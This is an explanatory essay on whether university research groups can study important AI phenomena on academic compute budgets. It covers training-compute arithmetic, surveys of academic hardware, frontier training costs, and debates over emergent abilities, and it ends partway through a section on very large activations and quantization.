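# Can important AI phenomena be studied on academic budgets, or do they require billion-dollar training runs?

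## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, after training on a very large collection of writing. Companies build the frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. An academic budget covers the computing that one university research group can get from its own hardware and grants, without a special allocation. University researchers disagree, among themselves and with colleagues in industry, about whether that is enough to study what is important in AI.

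Chesterman (2026), a vice provost at the National University of Singapore, writes that the centre of AI research has moved to private laboratories, and that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce the systems that science now relies on. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) states in an undated piece that many industry models are more than 50 times larger than academic ones. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) describes researchers, often students, who come to him in despair after someone in industry has dismissed academic work as irrelevant.

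### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters, or weights. Text enters as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. The loss measures how poor the predictions are, and it falls as the process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a general-purpose model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs).

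Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the correct answer to a sum. During inference, when the model is in use, its parameters stay fixed and it writes its output token by token. Recent "reasoning" models write out long intermediate working before they answer, so each use takes more computing.

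The Olmo 3 models illustrate the relative sizes of pretraining and post-training. They are fully open: their makers released the weights, training data, code and checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training). For the 7-billion-parameter model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 150 billion in an intermediate stage, compared with 45 billion in post-training for the whole family. The gap is much narrower in days. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives about 47 days for pretraining and the intermediate stages, on up to 1,024 GPUs, and about 9 days for post-training. The team ran each post-training stage several times to find good hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters).

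### What "scale" measures

Scale can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. A simple rule connects the three:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many, which adds four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) is an early source for the rule. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), calculates its compute figures the same way. It ignores the attention operation (the step that relates tokens to one another) because this typically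 took less than 10% of the total compute in the models of that time.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in about 33 hours.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much compute a model took to train. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to a list of current open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Llama-3.2-1B has 1 billion parameters, as in the example, but was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 450 times as much. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 14,000 times as much as the example. In "mixture-of-experts" models, only some of the parameters act on any one token, and the rule counts only those. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion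 of them active, and its training comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than that of Qwen3-8B, which is one-fiftieth its size.

The rule is rough. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that the factor typically falls between 5 and 8, and a fuller count for Llama 2 7B in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) comes out 12% above the simple one. Errors of that size hardly matter when the budgets under comparison differ a thousandfold. The omissions are more serious:

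- In reinforcement learning the model first has to write the answers that the training software will score. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts that writing separately, along with a pass of the same text through a second, reference model.
- Developers also use models to write training data. For Olmo 3 this took about 4.9 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor in use for one hour), according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).
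- Trial runs do not appear in the figure for the final model, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, say that experiments make up most of the expense of developing a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, and less from model size alone. A new behaviour may therefore come more from reinforcement learning, or from longer reasoning before each answer, than from a larger pretraining run. This possibility also makes it harder to say at what scale a behaviour appears.

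### What it means to study a phenomenon

"Studying" covers at least three activities, which differ considerably in cost. Memorisation, a model's tendency to reproduce documents from its training data, is a convenient phenomenon for illustrating them.

A researcher can try to detect memorization by giving the model the opening of a document and checking whether it supplies the rest. This requires permission to use the model and a modest budget for queries. A researcher can also try to explain memorization by tracing which parts of the network carry the stored text. This requires the weights and hardware that can run the model, but no pretraining. Access to the training data and checkpoints also helps a great deal. Or the researcher can measure how a change in training affects memorization, for instance how much more readily a model completes a document because the document was in its training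 data. This requires training one model with the document and one without.

Even the third activity can start from an existing model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) took a public checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B from the end of its first training stage, continued training it on data that included the study's own documents, and compared the result with a control model that went through identical post-training.

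An answer to one of these questions can mislead about another. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences word for word, although none of them had appeared verbatim in its training data. Someone who could only query the model would probably have concluded that it had seen the exact text. Bordt and Pawelczyk could rule that out because they controlled the training data.

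### The sceptical argument

The case against academic research on AI usually comes as a remark rather than an argument. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Important phenomena appear only above some scale.
2. Researchers cannot infer them from smaller models.
3. Studying them requires training the model that shows them.
4. Academic groups cannot pay for that, alone or together.

So academic groups cannot study important phenomena.

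The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, and the argument fails if any one of them is false. But the premises are sweeping, and a few counterexamples would still leave a weaker version of the argument, in which academic budgets are enough to study some important phenomena but not others. It would then be useful to ask which phenomena fall into each group.

Sceptics have grounds for each premise. For the first two, they can point to emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones of the same kind. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that such behaviour, by definition, cannot be studied in models below the threshold where it starts. The second premise also has support where nothing emerges suddenly. Lourie and colleagues quote a recent description of a "scaling gap", in which findings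 from small experiments often fail to carry over to production systems. They reply that much of the problem comes from badly chosen hyperparameters, to which small models are unusually sensitive. On the fourth premise, *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* (2026) concedes that nobody can give academics equal access to massive computing, and proposes that they pretrain small models on publicly funded testbeds instead.

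Whether the third premise is true depends on what "studying" means. It is plausible if studying means measuring the effect of a change in training. It is false for detection when the model is open to queries, and for much explanatory work when the weights are public.

Premise 1 also depends on what "important" means. If a phenomenon is important only when it bears on the next frontier product, premise 1 is close to true by definition. Raffel objects to this definition. He argues that people who call academic research useless assume that research is useful only if it helps a company improve a product or make money. He points out that most researchers and practitioners work at fairly small scales, so a method that reliably helps there helps a great many people. His objection does not refute premise 1, though. Raffel also wants to work on the risks of modern AI, and some of those risks may arise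 only in the most capable systems, so a researcher who rejects industry's idea of importance may still need to know about frontier models.

### What a cheaper experiment gives up

For questions about the effects of training, König and colleagues offer a way to say what is lost when money is short. Let ψ stand for a training recipe, meaning everything about a run that its designers control: architecture, data, hyperparameters, random seeds. Let a be a change to the recipe, which they call a treatment, and y an outcome such as a benchmark score. The effect of the change is

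τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

that is, the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, for that particular recipe. The ideal experiment trains many models each way and compares the averages. At frontier scale it is out of reach for companies too, since they make design decisions for models so large that they can train them only once. Companies and universities alike have to rely on substitutes, although companies can afford much larger ones.

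König and colleagues argue that there is "no free lunch", meaning that every saving in compute rests on assumptions that may be false and sometimes can't be tested. They sort the dangers by four types of validity taken from the empirical social sciences.

Statistical validity is the reliability of an estimate given the number of observations behind it. If a researcher trains one model on each of two datasets and the first scores higher, the difference may be due to chance. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that with a single run per condition, random starting values or the order of the data can produce such a difference. Small models have an advantage here because a group can afford to train them repeatedly.

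A study has internal validity if the change it examines caused the difference it observes. Newer model families reach a given benchmark score with far less compute than older ones. This could be due to better architectures or to training data, which developers increasingly tuned towards benchmark tasks over the same years. Comparing models by release date alone cannot separate the two causes.

A result from one setting has external validity if it also holds in the setting of interest. For example, the best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so a higher learning rate that improves a model with 1 billion parameters may harm one with 90 billion.

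An experiment has construct validity if it measures what the question is about. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a finished model on private documents as a substitute for pretraining. They train on each document several times, although the pretraining they are imitating uses each document only once. Repetition strengthens memorisation, while memorisation of examples from early in pretraining tends to fade quickly. König and colleagues conclude that this method exaggerates how much a pretrained model would leak.

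They then group the substitutes for the ideal experiment into three strategies. The most familiar is to use a proxy model, a smaller model that researchers train by a scaled-down version of the recipe in order to learn about a larger one. Proxy models are cheap enough for proper controlled experiments with repeats, but their external validity is in doubt. Only a run at a larger scale can show whether the result carries over, so a university group may have to rely on someone else for the final check. The other two strategies keep the large model but put construct validity at risk, because they replace either the treatment, as in the privacy example, or the outcome, for instance by estimating a benchmark score from a fraction of its questions.

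Observing existing models requires no training. Researchers look for patterns in published recipes and scores, so they can study models that cost others millions of dollars to train. Internal validity suffers most, because nobody assigned the recipes at random. Some developers also test many variants privately and publish only the best score, which makes their recipe look better than it is. Developers often keep the training data secret, and few large runs are well documented.

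The last strategy is to combine several experiments in one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk made ten modifications while training their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. By the compute rule, the run took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and ten separate runs would have taken ten times that. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had each used their own runs, and all five gave the same qualitative results. The weakness of this strategy is that the experiments can interfere with one another, because they all alter the same parameters. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this by continuing training from existing checkpoints and found the interactions negligible. However, their modifications touched only 1.8% of the training tokens and mostly concerned unrelated material. A change of architecture or learning rate affects the whole run, so it could not be combined with nine other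 experiments in this way. Both researchers also wrote the validity framework with two others, and it nonetheless lists interference as a central threat to such designs and notes that it has received little attention in the literature.

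## What university groups can spend and what frontier development costs

A training run like Bordt and Pawelczyk's, at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, would occupy a typical university group's GPUs for several weeks. That estimate comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed academic researchers about their hardware and estimated how long it would take to train Pythia-1B, a fully open 2023 model that needed the same amount of compute. A frontier run takes several hundred thousand times as much compute and accounts for only a small part of the company's research spending.

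### What a university group has

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed researchers for three weeks in April 2024, recruiting them through social media, word of mouth and academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers from 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% could not link several machines for one job, which limits the size of model they can train.

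The sample is small and self-selected, and respondents' computing resources varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected access to a national pool of 10,000 H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU. Only 10% of respondents could already use an H100, and most relied on the older A100 or cheaper cards.

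Pythia's developers trained its 1-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues looked for software settings that speed up training without changing the recipe, for example by dividing the model's working data among the GPUs instead of storing a full copy on each. They estimate that four A100 GPUs would need 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, to train the same model with the best combination of settings, compared with 41 days with the default settings.

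The researchers did not run the full training. They estimated the 18 days by timing a few steps on random data and scaling up. This is a best case because, by their own count of operations, the A100s would have to work at almost their full rated speed throughout, an assumption they call unrealistic elsewhere in the paper. The 41 days imply about 44% of rated speed, which is more typical of real training.

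Either figure is within reach of a group that owns such a machine, which cost about $85,000 at September 2024 prices. The paper's title refers to two more extreme choices. Four H100s, at $130,000, would take 8 days, and two second-hand consumer cards in a $4,000 desktop would take 108 days. Academic budgets reach their limit soon after that. Pythia-6.9B would take about a month on eight H100s, a $250,000 machine, and Khandelwal and colleagues did not consider anything larger.

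Only 17% of the academics surveyed reported pretraining experiments, with models of less than 1 billion parameters, while 70–80% used their GPUs for fine-tuning, inference or training small models.

Published papers suggest similar computing resources. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used very large clusters.

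The median of four GPUs is based on only the 17% or so of papers that stated a number, and roughly a fifth of the papers came from industry. Hao and colleagues also surveyed first authors and could compare their answers with the published figure for 140 papers. In 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, partly because papers leave out experiments that did not make the final version, and in 15% they had used fewer. Four is therefore probably an underestimate of the hardware behind a typical paper. It also reflects the questions people chose to work on with the hardware they had, and only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining.

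*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for papers from three natural language processing (NLP) conferences. It estimates each project's computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs by the chip's rated speed. The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is the rated speed of four A100s. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 11.7% reported nine or more. The typical project's hardware has become much faster, mainly because of newer chips, but it still fits in one machine.

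### How the divide opened

Universities once trained most of the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines 650 models that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. Among the quarter that used the most compute relative to other models of the same period, the share made by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams entirely from industry made around 81%.

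Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), an early study of the imbalance between industry and universities, has the phrase "compute divide" in its subtitle. The divide exists mainly because the compute used for large models has grown faster than any university budget could. Besiroglu and colleagues, drawing on estimates by Ganguli and colleagues (2022) and others, write that this compute had grown over a decade by a factor between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions.

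They also name causes other than money. Large clusters need specialist engineers, and few academic groups employ them. Academics also often prefer less crowded topics to making small improvements in a well-explored one. Many academics turned to models that companies had released. In 2021, 65 papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, studied or used BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018.

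The computing gap between industry and academia was much smaller in everyday research than in record-breaking models. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware in 2,333 NeurIPS papers from 2021 and found that teams with industry authors used machines about five times as powerful as those of other teams. Around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best academic group. This is a serious disadvantage for academics, but the figures also mean that much published industry research ran on fairly ordinary hardware.

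In November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still gave 2024 as the latest year for the academic share. Industry produced nearly 90% of that year's notable models, and Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, identified none from academia. This count includes notable models of every size, so it does not continue the series that fell from 65% to 10%, but it is consistent with that decline.

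The gap in research spending between universities is also widening. Allen and Taufer report that spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments with PhD programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year of a 2025 survey, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed.

### What frontier training costs

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 45 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive at release. The estimates covered the energy for the final training run and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. This cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), and at that rate the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gave results about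 twice as high on average, because cloud customers also pay the provider's margin.

As of September 2026, Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute is still about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the run at 246 million hours on H100 chips and $490 million. The estimate rests on what is known about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from there. Even less information is available for other closed models. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and marks the figure as speculative. Larger runs may well have taken place without enough public information for an estimate.

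The cost of the most expensive known training run has lately grown more slowly than its earlier trend of 2.4-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data and finds that this cost rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, when the earlier trend would have raised it about eighteenfold. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, offers two reasons. A much larger run would tie up most companies' chips for months and force them to link data centres in different places, which is inefficient. Companies had also found that they could improve a pretrained model by teaching it to reason, for a small fraction of the cost.

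The final training run is a small part of a company's research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares estimates for OpenAI with figures that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
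| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. Because experiments use hardware less efficiently than a long final run, they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. The estimates for the final runs are also uncertain, since Denain and Wu had to assume a rental price and how fully the chips were used.

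The price of one run therefore understates the gap between a company and a university. A university with $490 million could repeat a run of Grok 4's size if it already had the training recipe, but finding the recipe would also require experiments. If the final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024, the research computing would cost about $5 billion. Staff would be an additional cost. For four models, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues attribute 29–49% of the development cost to research staff and 47–67% to hardware for the final run and the experiments.

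The same figures suggest why imitation costs less than discovery. A frontier company has many plausible ideas and must spend heavily to find out which ones work at scale. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn this from publications, rumours and the behaviour of the leading models, or by training on those models' output. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. The follower can skip many of the failed experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its budget.

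MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Even MiniMax's fit is doubtful, because its share falls to about 12% without the estimated training cost of Hailuo, its family of video models. That figure is too low, since Denain and Wu could not remove the cost of Hailuo's experiments from the total. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

The argument remains plausible, and it applies to universities too. A group that retrains Pythia-1B starts from a published recipe and doesn't pay for the work that went into finding it. But followers save money by skipping comparisons that a scientist may need, since copying a recipe produces a working model without showing which parts of the recipe were necessary.

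Company budgets have grown a great deal since 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals cover all uses of computing, including serving customers.

### Four GPUs against one frontier run

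A year on four H100s makes a fair comparison, and a somewhat generous one, since most of the academics in the 2024 survey had slower chips. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the kind of arithmetic that training uses. If 4 × 10¹⁴ of these do useful work, the group gets

4 GPUs × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

With about 5 × 10²² FLOP a year, the group would need ten thousand years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about 34 years to match Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A year's computing is almost enough to repeat the training of Llama-3.2-1B. It would also cover about 26 runs the size of Pythia-1B, enough for a controlled experiment with repeats.

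At the same speed, the frontier run takes

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds per hour) ≈ 350 million GPU-hours

Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is lower, at 246 million chip-hours, which implies that each chip worked faster, at about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The difference is small compared with a factor of ten thousand.

People often assume that renting an H100 costs $2 to $3 an hour. Recent prices are in or just above this range, depending on the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For rental without a commitment, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026, updated in November) cites a market median of about $3.39. Narahari wrote it for Akash, which itself rents out GPUs.

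| | Four H100s for a year | A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 35,000 | 350 million |
| At $2 to $3 an hour | $70,000 to $105,000 | $0.7 to $1.0 billion |
| At $2.35 (one-year contract) | $82,000 | $0.8 billion |
| At $3.39 (no commitment) | $119,000 | $1.2 billion |

The contract price is the better guide for the large run, since nobody would rent that many chips by the hour. A company that owns its chips may pay even less. Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 works out to about $2 per chip-hour. By these estimates, the largest known training run cost somewhat less than a billion dollars, and the research programme around it cost considerably more.

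Small customers tend to pay more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, gives a price of $5.97 an hour per H100 for blocks reserved in advance from Amazon. At that price, four GPUs would cost $209,000 a year. This helps explain why so few academics rent. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that a university could buy a machine with eight A100s for less than $200,000, whereas reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

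Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, more than 400,000 times what the typical academic group in this comparison has. That ratio greatly exaggerates the difference between individual researchers, because OpenAI's chips also have to serve customers, complete final training runs and support every research team. Like academics, employees queue for chips, and when one large run occupies a company's chips for months, other experiments must shrink or wait. Frontier companies do not disclose how much computing an individual researcher can use.

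### Whether more computing brings more influence

If important work needed large amounts of computing, papers that used more GPUs should have more influence. Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, though it was stronger when they measured the hardware's total speed. They also compared accepted papers with 613 that were withdrawn by their authors or rejected by ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The withdrawn and rejected papers used somewhat less computing on average, but the two distributions were very similar.

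They write in their paper's discussion that more GPUs do not inherently lead to greater impact, but they write in its conclusion that access to more computing makes publication at a top venue more likely. Their comparison of accepted and rejected papers only weakly supports the claim about publication, because it comes from a single conference and does not separate the effect of computing from the other advantages of a rich institution.

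Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 NLP papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 5,360 reported both the type and the number of GPUs. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the reported computing power but received 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. These papers had a 14.5% chance of being among the most-cited 10%, compared with 9.1% for other papers.

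The researchers then adjusted for topic, year, conference and team size, and found that papers using ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding information about hardware to the statistical model increased the share of the variation in citation rank that it explained by less than half a percentage point. With a different citation ranking, the difference shrank to 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

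Both studies find a weak positive association. It may not be causal, and it probably overstates the benefit of the hardware, because groups with more GPUs tend to have other advantages too. The estimated effect shrank slightly when Chen and colleagues also controlled for authors' earlier citations and the standing of their institutions.

Citations are a limited measure of importance, and neither study covers the whole range of computing. Conference papers rarely describe frontier training runs, which companies report in their own documents or keep secret. The results indicate that a group with 40 GPUs has only a small advantage in citations over a group with four, but they can't be used to estimate what a researcher would gain from 100,000. The studies also don't count the computing used to train someone else's model. A paper based only on queries to a commercial model may report no GPUs,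 although the work depends on a training run that cost a company many millions of dollars.

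## Behaviour that appears only above a certain scale

The sceptic's first premise is that important phenomena appear only above some scale. The best-known evidence for it is the survey *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defined emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On a graph of test scores against training compute, the score stays close to chance up to some point and then climbs well above it. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples, and these four show how widely the thresholds vary:

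| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 15 hours |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 5 to 6 months |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 6 years |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 50 years |

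The last column assumes that four H100s do about 5 × 10²² FLOP a year. It counts only arithmetic and ignores memory limits, although the two largest models would not fit in the memory of four GPUs.

A university group could reach the lowest threshold in the table overnight, while the highest is about 28,000 times as high. An ability that emerges with scale therefore does not necessarily require a frontier model. But results on the Word in Context test support scepticism about research on small budgets. GPT-3 scored no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times as much compute, later scored above chance. Researchers with only models up to GPT-3's size could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the design was the problem.

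These models date from 2020 to 2022, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a correct answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

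exact-match accuracy = p^L

while the average number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens:

| Per-token accuracy | Whole answer right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises more than fivefold. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right and would usually score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

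Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying 2-digit numbers and adding 4-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. With a larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified. That figure is weak evidence unless we know how often BIG-Bench used those metrics. The rescored outputs are stronger evidence, although Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors in real models are not independent.

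Where this explanation holds, a small model already has the ability in a weak form, and a finer metric can measure it. This helps researchers study how the ability develops, but it helps less when the all-or-nothing result matters, as it often does in practice. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Other jumps remain when researchers change the metric. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and still found a jump on MMLU and a test of common sense.

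Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) relate such jumps to pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens for each, and tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. Scores on eight of them improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold was the same for all three model sizes. Models with equal loss also had roughly equal scores, regardless of size.

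Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics, including the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, so lower is better. It improved before the loss reached 2.2, but was still no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four answers a probability of 25%. A model can improve that much by spreading its probabilities more evenly, without getting better at identifying the right answer. Some of the smooth improvement Schaeffer and colleagues found with this metric may have the same cause.

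*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports such changes in small models, under several continuous measures at once. A sudden change during training is different from a jump between model sizes, but a small group can study it directly.

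A third source of jumps is luck. Studies of scale usually train one model of each size, but the result depends on the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump if one happened to fail and the next size up succeeded.

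The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, so the scoring did not cause the split. They also found a real minimum size. Single-layer models, however wide, were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer numbers. Some three-layer models succeeded, although most models did so only at considerably larger sizes.

Repeating this with large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two trained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, reset their last layers to random values and continued training them. They did this 80 times for each mixture of data. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at least 25%, the level expected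 from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models reliably reached that level at 10%.

Resetting the last layers of a trained model only weakly approximates a new pretraining run, and much of what these models regained was the answer format. Still, a group that can train a hundred small models can estimate the probability that an ability appears. If an ability is missing from a company's only frontier run, the company can't tell whether models of that size can't learn it or the run was unlucky.

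### Four meanings of "needs scale"

These results suggest four things that people may mean when they say that a behaviour needs scale:

- It needs a minimum number of parameters. Longer training does not help a model below the minimum, like the one-layer models that could not add longer numbers. But the minimum may be far below the size at which the behaviour usually appears.
- It needs a certain amount of training compute. A smaller model may then show it after training on more text, which is no cheaper but requires less memory.
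- It needs a low enough pretraining loss. Any improvement that lowers the loss for the same money then makes the behaviour cheaper to study. The results of Du and colleagues fit this meaning best.
- It depends on the training recipe, and size only makes it stronger or more likely. A different recipe may then produce it in a smaller model or remove it from a larger one.

A graph of scores against model size is usually not enough to distinguish these explanations, because in most model families the larger models also received more compute and reached a lower loss, and all of them shared one training recipe. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that changes the recipe while keeping the size fixed.

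### Very large activations

Researchers have done such experiments on activations, the numbers that each layer of a network produces and the next layer works on. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to run large models in half the usual memory by storing numbers as 8-bit integers, a form of compression called quantization. The simplest method scales a set of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds them all to whole numbers. One very large activation can destroy the information in all the others, because it widens the gaps between the rounded values. If the largest activation is 3, those values are 0.024 apart on the original scale. If it is 60, they are 0.47 apart, and everything smaller than about 0.24 becomes zero.

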